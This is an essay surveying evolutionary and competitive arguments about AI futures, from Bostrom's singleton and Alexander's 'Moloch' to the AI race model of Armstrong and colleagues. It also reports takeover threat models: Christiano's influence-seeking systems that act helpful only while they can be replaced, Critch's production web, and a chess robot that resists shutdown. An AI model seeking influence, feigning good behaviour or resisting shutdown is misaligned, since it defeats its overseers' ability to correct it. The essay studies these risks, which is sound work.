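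Bostrom gives three reasons to expect that a free market would not sustain enough eudaemonic life, even though people who value it could pay for it themselves. First, more productive agents might rob the others, either openly or by influencing legislation. Second, values might gradually be lost over generations. If 1% of each eudaemonic generation defected and nobody came back, 37% of the original line would remain after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500, even without any competition. Third, the survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good. Even if a million people want it, each knows that their own contribution will hardly affect the result, so each spends the money on something else.

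### Why a local tax would fail

One country could introduce this tax, but Bostrom argues that selection would then resume among countries. Suppose one country holds its two types equal and therefore grows at 2.5% per period, while a rival without the tax consists almost entirely of outsourcers and grows at 3%. The rival's relative size increases each period by a factor of 1.03/1.025, so it doubles about every 142 periods. After 1,000 periods, a rival that started at the same size would be about 130 times as large. If a period is a day, which is conceivable for uploads, the first doubling takes less than five months.

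The figure depends on how much the policy protects:

| Eudaemonic share held constant | Growth per period | Periods for a 3% rival to double in relative size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 142 |
| 10% | 2.9% | 714 |
| 1% | 2.99% | 7,139 |

A small reserve takes few resources, but under these assumptions diverting any resources eventually becomes too great a disadvantage. Bostrom adds that a power that foresees its decline may abandon the policy long before anyone overtakes it. Like Butler's manufacturer, a state in this position can't stop without falling behind its competitors.

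A singleton has no external rivals, so it could adopt a policy that slows growth without being outcompeted. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, a stable alliance and even a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. This broad definition makes the claim easier to accept. Any rule against a competitive advantage must bind everyone who competes, but a sufficiently strong treaty could also achieve that.

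Even so, the argument needs two further premises. The first is that the faster-growing power keeps its policy, rather than growing rich first and becoming eudaemonic afterwards. The second is that being relatively small is dangerous, or at least a disadvantage. Many small states survive next to large ones, though Bostrom can reply that they have not yet had to do so for many doublings.

His account of space settlement is also hard to reconcile with his pessimism about preventing variants. A singleton can't police colonies thousands of light years apart, so he proposes that all colonists have a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on. He thinks better checks could bring the chance of defection close to zero. But if engineers can preserve one desire for millions of years, perhaps they could preserve a love of music too. A narrow desire may be easier to verify than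 a whole character, and the singleton could delay colonisation until its methods worked. Even so, he is more optimistic about stable values when his own remedy needs them than when he rejects the idea of preventing variants.

Bostrom's argument assumes that the bad course is the default, but he writes that we have no strong reason to accept or reject that assumption. He adds that even if it is true, and even if only a singleton could prevent that course, what to promote today is a separate question.

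### Evolution without copying errors

Bostrom had dealt with accurate copying in a few paragraphs. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made it central to his case against loose talk of evolution. He responded to a claim that limited resources and competitors who pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure, and asked how much pressure they produce.

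He uses an equation due to George Price. In its simplest form, the change in the average of a characteristic from one generation to the next equals the covariance between that characteristic and relative fitness. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. Suppose half of a population spends four hours a day on music and leaves one copy each, while the other half spends none and leaves 1.1 copies each. The musicians make up 1/2.1 of the next generation, so the average falls from two hours to 1.905, and the covariance is −0.095. If everybody spent nearly the same time on music, or left nearly the same number of copies, the covariance and the change would both be close to zero.

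The equation in this form also assumes that offspring inherit the characteristic. Yudkowsky argues that corporations don't meet this assumption, because a spun-off company inherits its parent's character only roughly and its parent's chief executive can't be copied. DNA copying introduces only about one error per hundred million letters per generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage has time to spread through a population, which in his example takes 768 generations. Bankruptcy weeds out bad companies, but people design most of what makes the good ones work.

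Self-copying nanomachines fail for the opposite reason, which is that they could copy themselves almost perfectly. If engineers encrypted their instructions so that a single changed bit scrambled everything, errors would produce only machines that don't work. There also wouldn't be many generations, since a hundred doublings turn one machine into about 10³⁰. After that, selection continues only if a large part of the population keeps dying and making room.

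Bostrom had already mentioned encrypted replicators three years earlier, and most of this argument doesn't undermine his essay. Yudkowsky asks when selection can build complicated new organs, which takes a long series of improvements. In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, people and uploads design the modules, and selection only determines which designs multiply. A reader made a similar point under Yudkowsky's post, arguing that a single mutation that removes the limit on a machine's copying would be enough to cause a disaster.

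Yudkowsky's conditions are a stronger objection to the singleton argument, where the competitors are states or alliances. These are few, seldom reproduce, and change their policies when their leaders change. Bostrom's argument doesn't require reproduction, because a power can also gain on its rivals by growing. But in the example the rival has to keep the same policy for 142 periods to double its relative size, and few governments have kept any economic policy for 142 years. Powers run by exact copies of one mind would be far more consistent.

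### Armies of loyal copies

Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, examined that possibility in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He describes groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for the group's aims, and calls these groups superorganisms, by analogy with ant colonies.

Besides replacing tired workers with rested copies, a superorganism could improve its members by experiment. It could try a new teaching method or a change to the brain software on thousands of copies, keep the best results and delete the rest. It could also keep its values steady. Copies drift apart as their experiences differ, but they won't drift far if each works only briefly before a fresh copy of the same tested original replaces it.

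Some people already hold views that would make this acceptable. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. He argues that near subsistence, even a modest gain in productivity would let such groups outbid everyone else for computers.

Superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would lose hardware and copies that it could replace, and if it doubled in size every month, it would recover in a little over three months.

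Superorganisms make Bostrom's singleton easier to create, because identical, incorruptible copies could staff its police and bureaucracy. Two powers that distrust each other could set up joint inspection teams with copies from both sides, and regularly reset the inspectors so that neither side could use them as spies. An agreement to limit competition might then be enforceable. But the same staff could also run what Shulman calls an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism", with one guard for every resident.

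He concludes that the risk from endless competition falls while the risk from a singleton with bad values rises. Selection might also make emulations quite inhuman before any singleton forms, so he recommends choosing and raising the first emulations carefully.

Bostrom acknowledges this danger only briefly, in his closing paragraph, where he says a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. The danger deserves more space, because the features that let a singleton control evolution would also protect it from correction. A singleton would have no neighbours to lose people and ideas to, as a country may when its idea of the good life is mistaken. Someone would also have to decide which minds count as eudaemonic for tax purposes, and a regime could use that power against minds it disliked. Whether to take the risk depends on how likely the bad evolutionary course is, and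 Bostrom gives no estimate. Waiting for better evidence would help, but coordination becomes much harder once competitors have dispersed into space.

### The price of good intentions

In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Shulman (2012) disputed the assumption that valuing happiness slows a competitor down, which had made the singleton seem necessary. He imagines two civilisations that start colonising the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible.

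Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to spread almost as fast as the Locusts, because they can put off creating happy lives until the race is over. Both send out self-copying probes, and until the race ends, the Eudaimonians' values only require each probe to carry some extra instructions. A probe already needs a huge store of data for navigation and manufacturing, and its engines and shielding weigh far more than any data. He guesses that the instructions might slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which is less than the difference an unlucky meteorite strike could make.

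In the earlier calculation, a power that cared about happiness lost half a percentage point of growth, and its rival doubled in relative size every 142 periods. If the caring power lost only one part in a trillion per period, the doubling would take about 700 billion periods. Shulman acknowledges that even this loss would be too much in a race without end. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so there is only a limited amount to win.

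One commenter on the post replied that the strategy takes a lot of foresight and self-control, and a second answered that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a person. Another worried that colonies might have to use all their resources for defence and never reach the time for enjoyment. That objection seems more serious, because an arms race between neighbours can continue after all the empty territory has been claimed.

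Shulman's argument applies to agents that plan ahead and can keep a goal unchanged without acting on it. This would be harder in an economy of emulations living near subsistence. They would have to work without rest for generations while still caring about music they never heard, and lenders might prefer workers who didn't plan to spend money on such things. Even so, Shulman's argument considerably weakens the claim that only a singleton could save what we value, because patient agents with secure values and defensible territory could hold a large part of the universe without one.

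### What *Superintelligence* kept and changed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) returned to the argument in a chapter on multipolar outcomes, meaning futures in which several superintelligent powers compete. Much of the 2004 essay reappears almost word for word. The firm that sells arithmetic is now called Gauss-Modules, Inc., and he calls the uninhabited society "a Disneyland without children". He is a little more cautious about the observation selection effect, writing that life's long record on Earth may offer "scant support" for optimism, whereas in 2004 he held that it offered none.

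The main addition, which draws heavily on Hanson, is an account of what would happen to ordinary humans. Bostrom compares them with horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s, once tractors and cars could do their work. The population later recovered to nearly 10 million because richer Americans could afford to ride for pleasure. People might likewise keep some jobs where customers prefer a human.

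Unlike horses, people own property and can vote. Owners of capital now receive about 30% of world income and workers about 70%. If machines did all the work, nearly everything would go to the owners. If world income rose a hundredfold while the human share fell to 5%, humans would still receive five times the whole world's income before the change. Bostrom thinks that even one country could afford to support everybody on Earth.

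Reproduction could undo this. He imagines clans that each choose how much to save and how fast to multiply. A clan whose wealth grows faster than its numbers gets richer per head, while one that multiplies without limit ends up at subsistence. If a government keeps taking from the first clan to support the children of the second, both end up at subsistence. This complicates his 2004 remedy, since a subsidy for every new eudaemonic mind would encourage the creation of more. The subsidy would protect their way of life only if copying were limited.

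Bostrom also considers whether emulated workers would be happy. Their owners could adjust their moods, so their happiness would depend on which mood is most productive. It might be joyful eagerness, which would make the emulation economy close to paradise. It might also be anxious concentration, and he pictures a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break, in 49 years, will also be his death. He says we don't know which it would be. He expects the period of human-like emulations to be short anyway, and thinks the artificial minds that follow might have no use for pleasure or pain.

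In 2004 Bostrom presented a singleton as the remedy for runaway competition and gave its dangers one sentence. The first danger he discusses in his 2014 book is a single superintelligence that takes over the world with the wrong goals. He then turns to multipolar outcomes, partly because some people hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check, and warns that such a world might be neither attractive nor lasting. One competitor might make a second breakthrough and defeat the rest, or the competitors might merge through superorganisms or treaties. In the meantime, he sees great value in keeping somebody or something able to intervene if competition turns out badly.

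## "Moloch" and models of competitive races, 2013–2021

Bostrom's worries about competition reached many readers through Scott Alexander's blog post "Meditations on Moloch", published in 2014, the same year as *Superintelligence*. Alexander discusses a future of unconscious machines alongside polluted lakes, sweatshops and arms races, and argues that the same kind of competition produces them all. People have so far limited this competition, but he expects new technology to remove those limits.

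Moloch is a god in the Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children. In Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* (1956), the name stands for whatever fills a rich civilisation with prisons, smokestacks and asylums. Many commentators take Ginsberg's Moloch to mean capitalism. Alexander uses the name more broadly, for any system in which people follow their incentives to a result they all hate. He thinks picturing the system as a person makes it easier to notice that nobody is in charge. The name also fits because Moloch's worshippers gave up what they loved most in exchange for victory in war.

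### Fish farms, armies and rats

In the general pattern Alexander describes, people competing for something find they can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who do prosper, and the rest must follow or drop out. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but what they gave up is gone. This is a *multipolar trap*, and everyone in it would prefer that no one made the sacrifice. Alexander gives fourteen examples, from cancer to the United States Congress.

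One of them comes from an older essay that he reposted in 2017 as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly income by $1, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm uses a filter, each earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He earns $999 and everybody else earns $699, so his neighbours start to switch theirs off too.

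When *k* farms pollute, a polluter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*. Switching a filter back on always costs a farmer $299, the $300 to run it minus the $1 of damage he avoids. Once more than 300 farms pollute, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered, yet each would still lose money by switching his filter back on. A voluntary pact fails for the same reason, since a farmer earns the most by being the only one who stays out of it. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter.

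His example of arms races involves fewer competitors. Large countries, he writes, spend between 5% and 30% of their budgets on defence, mostly on weapons that nobody fires. Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries have 100 units each and can spend either 5 or 15 on arms. If they spend the same amount, neither can threaten the other, and each keeps 95 or 85 units. If only one arms heavily, it can extort 20 units from its neighbour, which leaves it with 105 and the neighbour with 75. Each country ends up with more by arming heavily, whatever the other does, so both arm heavily and keep 85. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

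The third case, about rats on an island, resembles the earlier example of the music lovers at the Malthusian equilibrium. The first rats to arrive make art. Once the island can feed no more rats, a sect that gives up art to look for food gradually replaces the artists, even if no rat wants or understands this result.

### When choice and selection lead to the same place

Alexander treats these cases as one phenomenon, but they involve different mechanisms. Two governments could enter an arms race quickly and without any heredity, while the rats lose their art through natural selection, without any of them choosing to give it up. So an argument about prisoner's dilemmas doesn't automatically apply to natural selection.

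The fish farms fall between choice and selection because the farmers copy whoever earns most. The practices they copy can meet Lewontin's conditions, since farms differ, imitators resemble the farm they imitate, and profitable practices attract more imitators. Polluters earn $300 more than filterers at every level of pollution, so the lake ends up dirty whether farmers calculate, imitate or go bankrupt at different rates. Choice and selection lead to the same result here because farmers want profit, profit also makes a practice spread, and every farm shares the same water.

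Individual choice and selection have different results when individuals want something that doesn't help them multiply. A rat that loves art will keep composing all its life, but selection will remove the art later as the rat's line dies out. Selection also explains little about arms races, because Yudkowsky's objection to saying that corporations evolve applies to countries too. Governments arm because they fear their neighbours, and would do so even if no unarmed country had ever disappeared.

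Selection can even favour filtering. Suppose one lake has a thousand farms that all filter, another has a thousand that all pollute, and every $1,000 of profit pays for a new farm of the same kind on an empty lake. After a month the clean lake has produced 700 new farms and the dirty one none, so the share of farms that filter has risen from 50% to 63%. A farmer on the clean lake could still gain $299 by turning off the filter. Whether filtering survives depends on how often polluters enter clean lakes relative to how fast those lakes produce new farms. Alexander's example of cancer has the same structure. Cancer cells outgrow their neighbours, but bodies that suppress them leave more descendants, so most cells in most bodies cooperate.

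Another of his examples involves neither copying nor competition for a prize. Drawing on Bostrom's remark about a dystopia without a dictator, he imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anybody who breaks or fails to enforce either rule. All the citizens hate this system, but it lasts. One reliable announcement could end it, because if everyone agreed to stop at the same moment, nobody would have a reason to start again. An agreement to stop polluting the lake would need permanent inspection, because people would start breaking it on the first day.

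### What holds the competition back

Alexander asks why people still have music and holidays if such traps are everywhere, and gives four reasons. He thinks technology threatens all of them.

One is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it feast until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks humanity is living through a similar windfall, which he calls "the dream time", a term from Hanson. Slow human reproduction has helped it last. He cites Quiverfull, a movement of Christians who have very large families. They calculate that if they began as 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be half the population within three generations. But they acknowledge in their own article that 80% of very religious children leave the church. At that rate, a couple with eight children would keep only 1.6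 of them in the movement, too few to replace the parents. Hanson's copied minds would not be limited by slow reproduction or by children leaving.

Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who denied his workers food and sleep would get less work out of them, so cruelty stops being profitable at some point. Alexander expects drugs to shift this limit, and a robot that never sleeps would remove it.

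The third restraint is that competitors often win by giving people what they want. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept. Alexander calls this arrangement fragile. If a pesticide raises the yield but slowly poisons customers who don't know about it, competition favours the pesticide. If a machine picks coffee more cheaply, the owner no longer has to please the pickers. Once machines can do every job, Alexander argues, most people will have nothing to offer as workers and no money to spend as customers. He says little about property, conceding only that a few robot owners might do well. Bostrom had pointed out that even a small human share of a much larger world income could support everyone, so the outcome depends heavily on who owns the machines and whether governments tax them.

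Alexander has long-term hope for only one restraint, coordination. It requires an agreement and a way of enforcing it, which a government, a guild, a religion or a circle of friends can provide. Technology helps people organise, but it also lets them set up markets that no government can trace or close. A superintelligence would also, by definition, be stronger than everyone who tried to coordinate against it.

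### A gardener for the universe

If coordination fails, Alexander sees two possible endings. In one, which he takes from Yudkowsky, a superintelligence pursues some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and uses up everything else. The other is Hanson's economy of copied minds, which in Alexander's version edit themselves until they want only to compete. The final step, which he takes from Bostrom, is that competitors can become more efficient by giving up consciousness.

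He also draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who called the forces that punish weak societies "Gnon", a scrambled abbreviation of "Nature and Nature's God". Land argues that societies decline when they defy these forces, for instance by supporting people who could not survive on their own, and he advises them to comply. Alexander accepts much of Land's description but rejects his advice because he thinks Land has overlooked the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. If so, the winner of the competition may care about nothing of value, however intelligent it is, and people would gain nothing lasting by siding with it.

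Alexander is more sympathetic to another blogger's plan for a society that protects itself with strong traditions and a central authority. But foreign armies, companies and ideas would still compete with it. Bostrom thought a tax in one country would fail for the same reason. Alexander concludes that people need a "Gardener" over the whole universe, a superintelligence that shares human values and can suppress every competitor, as Bostrom's singleton would. Alexander thinks this is within reach because the first machine able to improve itself might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

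Earlier in the essay, Alexander considers monarchy as a solution, since a king without rivals doesn't have to sacrifice anything to compete. Readers replied that real kings never stop competing, because they depend on generals and officials who may replace them. That objection wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that ran its own factories and police, but nobody could correct its mistakes. The gardener and the paperclip maker would have the same power and differ only in their goals. Alexander's hope therefore depends on people giving the first such machine the right goals before it takes off, and his essay offers no method for doing that.

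In *Moloch*, a reply to the essay, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested that less coordination might be enough. The reply proposed a variant of Hanson's economy in which engineers build workers from parts of emulations, without destroying anyone or making the workers conscious. Humans and complete emulations would own the capital. Such an economy would be no more tragic than today's, which also runs on unconscious machines. The proposal still needs a rule against conscious workers, which would hold only if unconscious ones cost no more or if somebody enforced it. This is a much smaller demand than a ruler for the universe.

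### Whether Moloch is winning

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Alexander's examples in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) and found that the disasters had mostly not happened. Coffee is not routinely poisoned, employers often pay more than the minimum wage, and most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy. The United States has long complained that its allies spend too little on defence. This fits poorly with the arms race example, because a country in a pure prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours should not need urging to arm.

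Mowshowitz blames a hidden assumption of *perfect competition*. Economists use the term for a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and full information, where the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. A firm in such a market can't afford any kindness that raises its costs. Real firms have distinctive products and loyal customers, which gives them some slack. Even perfect competition is less destructive than Alexander suggests. A reader of the reply pointed out that it removes only the profit a firm earns beyond what it could make in another industry.

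Alexander could accept most of this, since he had already called the present unusually safe and explained why. He and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about whether that safety is temporary luck. Mowshowitz thinks luck as consistent as humanity's must have a cause worth studying. But he doesn't expect the usual defences to work against artificial general intelligence or any other very strong optimising process. His reply is therefore a good answer to pessimism about coffee and wages, but not to Alexander's fears about AI.

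*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* also objects to the assumption that people are completely selfish, and suggests that making them 95% selfish would help a great deal. On the lake, a farmer who valued his neighbours' money at 5% of his own still would not run a filter alone. His waste costs the other 999 farmers $999 in total, which he would count as a loss of about $50, far below the $299 he saves by not filtering. But he might help pay for an inspector. Suppose an inspector costs $10,000 a month, or $10 per farm, and makes everyone filter, which raises each farm's income from nothing to $700. A contribution of $10 then buys a thousandth of a benefit worth $700,000. Only 70 cents of this goes to the farmer himself, so a purely selfish farmer would refuse, but the slightly generous farmer would count the $699 that goes to his neighbours as $35, which is more than his $10 contribution.

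A little goodwill therefore achieves more when people use it for enforcement than when they use it to restrain only themselves. One of Alexander's readers proposed an easy way to do this in science. Researchers can praise colleagues whose methods are slightly stricter than average and criticise those whose methods are laxer, which should raise standards without any central agreement.

### A race to build the first AI

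A year before Alexander's essay, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled how such a trap might operate among AI developers. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

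Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters. When μ is small, all teams are about equally capable, so the team that takes the biggest risk is likely to win.

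Armstrong and colleagues look for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are *n* teams, all at safety level *s*, and nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, since its own victory would bring *s* on average and the rival's would bring *s*(1 − *e*). The cut therefore gains it ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

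*s* = μ / (*en*)

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team gains an advantage from the risk, because each still wins half the races. If both chose full safety, each team's expected value would be 0.5 instead of 0.25.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

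| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of skill μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk falls when teams feel less enmity and when skill matters more, as one would expect. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing, because a team that learns it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks. When every team knows everything, the strongest cuts its precautions just far enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, so close races are dangerous. At full enmity, a leader with a margin of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

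Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. When each team knows only its own capability, and *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, merging them, and steering research towards approaches where recklessness brings little advantage. Secrecy would often help in the model, but they note that it can make trust harder to build. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper, readers suggested adding a government regulator and argued that teams may have to make a system fairly safe for it to work at all. Either change to the model would set a minimum level of safety. In the example with two teams and a 50% risk, a minimum of 0.8 would reduce the risk to 20% without changing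 either team's chance of winning.

The model contains no natural selection, because the race happens only once and nothing in it leaves copies. A treaty that bound the existing teams would therefore end the danger if no new team joined. Geoffrey Hinton later warned about races between companies. Companies release one system after another, and a company that gained customers by skimping on safety could use the income to build its next system. Carelessness might then spread in a more Darwinian way, but only if the company kept skimping on safety and no accident ruined it first.

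### Patterns that survive training

All these competitors are people, or organisations that people run. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the argument to patterns of behaviour inside trained systems. He doubted that catastrophe would begin with a malicious machine surprising its makers, and described two other ways things could go wrong.

The slower failure happens because machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. A city can train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes, but this number also falls if victims stop reporting. As such systems become more powerful, the figures may keep improving while the things people cared about get worse. Alexander's poisoned coffee is a similar case, since sales keep rising even when they no longer reflect what is good for customers.

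The other failure is closer to Darwin's theory. *What failure looks like* compares training with competitive economies and natural ecosystems, all of which can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. Training searches through many behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would have reason to score well, because people deploy and trust the systems that do. Its score would look the same as that of a system that only wanted to do its job.

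Suppose, with invented figures, that a search covers 1,000 systems. Ninety are honest systems that do the job well because they aim to, ten do it well because they want influence, and 900 do it badly. Keeping only the good performers raises the share of influence-seekers from 1% to 10% and the share of honest systems from 9% to 90%, so there are still nine honest systems for every influence-seeker. The ratio changes only if influence-seekers do better after the test, perhaps because they are good at winning over the people who decide which system to use next. If each round of deployment produced 10% more copies of them than of honest systems, they would become the majority after 24 rounds.

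Training is selection only in a loose sense, because the patterns inside a single network don't reproduce. Deployment can meet Lewontin's conditions, because companies run many copies of a successful system and often build the next version from it. The argument for greedy patterns is strongest where both processes operate, but it depends on how often training produces systems that seek influence.

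Christiano thought that such patterns could eventually dominate a system's behaviour and cause a sudden breakdown. An influence-seeking system would have a reason to be helpful only while people could replace it, so the breakdown would come with little warning, even after a long record of good behaviour.

### Companies that trade without people

Christiano's greedy patterns belong to particular systems, which somebody might find and switch off. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, described a danger that does not depend on any particular system. He used the term "robust agent-agnostic processes" for processes that continue almost regardless of which agents carry out which parts, such as wars and economies. If one soldier deserts, another takes his place and the war goes on. Critch argued that some of these processes could threaten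 humanity's existence as automation improves.

In his best-known story, companies buy software to advise their managers and find that it can replace the managers. Fully automated companies make deals faster than others, so they come to trade mostly with one another. Some supply materials, land or electricity, and others can build almost anything from them with robots and 3D printers. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. People enjoy the cheap goods but gradually lose track of what the companies are doing, and by the time they want to stop the web, they can't. It keeps using up farmland, water and air until humans can no longer survive.

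This extends Alexander's example of a steel company and a robot company to a whole economy, and adds an account of how such an economy might come about. Every step is profitable for the company that takes it, and companies that refuse lose business to those that don't. Removing any single company would change very little.

Commenters asked why any of these companies would act against its own shareholders, since a company that served its shareholders faithfully would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as the rest. Competition may force a company to invest well, but it doesn't determine what the company does with the proceeds. If the company never passes them on to people, its software is not doing what its owners want, and the problem is ordinary misalignment. Another researcher guessed that making individual systems do what people intend was still the better use of technical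 effort.

Critch replied that companies with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend to outcompete those with other goals, such as good relationships between parents and children. He agreed that this would be a failure of bargaining. Alexander's loop of steel and robots also depended on the premise that firms that reinvest everything outgrow firms that pay some of it out. A difference in growth rates alone would leave people with a shrinking share of resources. It would threaten their lives only if the larger companies could take or ruin what they live on.

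Companies that serve their owners faithfully might still ruin the environment. In Alexander's story, every fish farm served its owner perfectly, and together the farms polluted the lake. Owners in a production web would likewise receive all the profit from their own company's output but bear only a small part of the damage to the air and soil. Making each company's software obedient would not remove this incentive to pollute, though obedient software might help owners negotiate a rule and check that everyone kept it.

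## The deep learning pioneers on evolution, 2019–2026

Evolutionary arguments about machines reached a much larger audience when some of the scientists behind modern AI took them up. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers of connections. LeCun has used evolution to argue that machines won't want to dominate us, while Hinton and Bengio fear that competition could give machines the drives they now lack.

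### Horns, elephants and the drive to dominate

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own history. Our primate ancestors were often violent, and the clever ones gained rank and left more offspring. But LeCun and Zador see intelligence as only a means to an end, which no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. They attribute the wish to survive, found even in the simplest organisms, to natural selection. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador conclude that the systems' intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

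LeCun and Zador infer from other animals that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are also very intelligent, but the females don't seek dominance.

This is good evidence that a clever creature need not enjoy power. It doesn't weaken Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, which resists being switched off only because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom also holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal, but this alarms him because the goal might be a bad one. LeCun and Zador assume that people will choose the goals and get them right. They mention Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm human beings, but don't explain how an engineer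 would make a robot obey it.

Their argument also concerns only the past. Barricelli's numbers had no evolutionary history when he fed them into the computer, but they soon produced parasites. LeCun and Zador accept that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight a world war under human command. Each side would probably build more of whichever robots survived, which would favour the instinct that LeCun and Zador say robots lack.

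LeCun later gave a different reason not to worry, which the journalist Nicholas Thompson put to Hinton in an interview, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In Thompson's summary, LeCun thinks current language models can't plan, have no model of the world, and would turn against people only if somebody designed bad intentions into them. Hinton replied that the systems were improving in all those respects. An argument based on what machines can't do weakens as they improve, whereas the 2019 argument, if it worked, would apply to a machine of any ability.

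### Weight sharing and immortal software

Hinton left Google in 2023, at 75. He told the interviewer in Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at that age, but chose the date so that he could speak freely to the *New York Times* on 1 May. In an earlier conversation with Thompson, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he said he became frightened early in 2023, when he decided that digital computers have an advantage that brains can never have. He had been trying to work out how a different kind of hardware might run large language models on 30 watts instead of megawatts. Until then, he had assumed for 50 years that computers would improve if people made them more like brains.

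The advantage is *weight sharing*. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, called weights. Suppose there are three identical copies of a network, and consider just two of their weights:

1. Each copy reads a different text and works out how its weights should change to improve its predictions. One copy gets +0.3 and 0, another gets 0 and −0.6, and the last gets +0.3 and 0.
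2. The copies average these changes, which gives +0.2 and −0.2.
3. Every copy applies the average.

The copies are still identical, and each has learned from all three texts although it read only one. If they average after every step and the texts are equally long, the result is the same as if one network had taken each step on all three texts together. If they learn separately for longer before averaging, the result is only approximately the same. In his May 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio notes that developers already train very large networks this way, on many machines at once.

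People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so the strength of a connection in one brain is of no use in another. When he teaches, Hinton says, he produces sentences and his listeners try to change their brains so that they might have said the same thing. Copies of a network, by contrast, can exchange trillions of bits. If each spoken word carried ten bits, a person talking at 150 words a minute would have to talk nonstop for almost 1,300 years to convey one trillion bits. This exaggerates the gap, because many of the bits in a weight change carry little useful knowledge, but the gap is still enormous.

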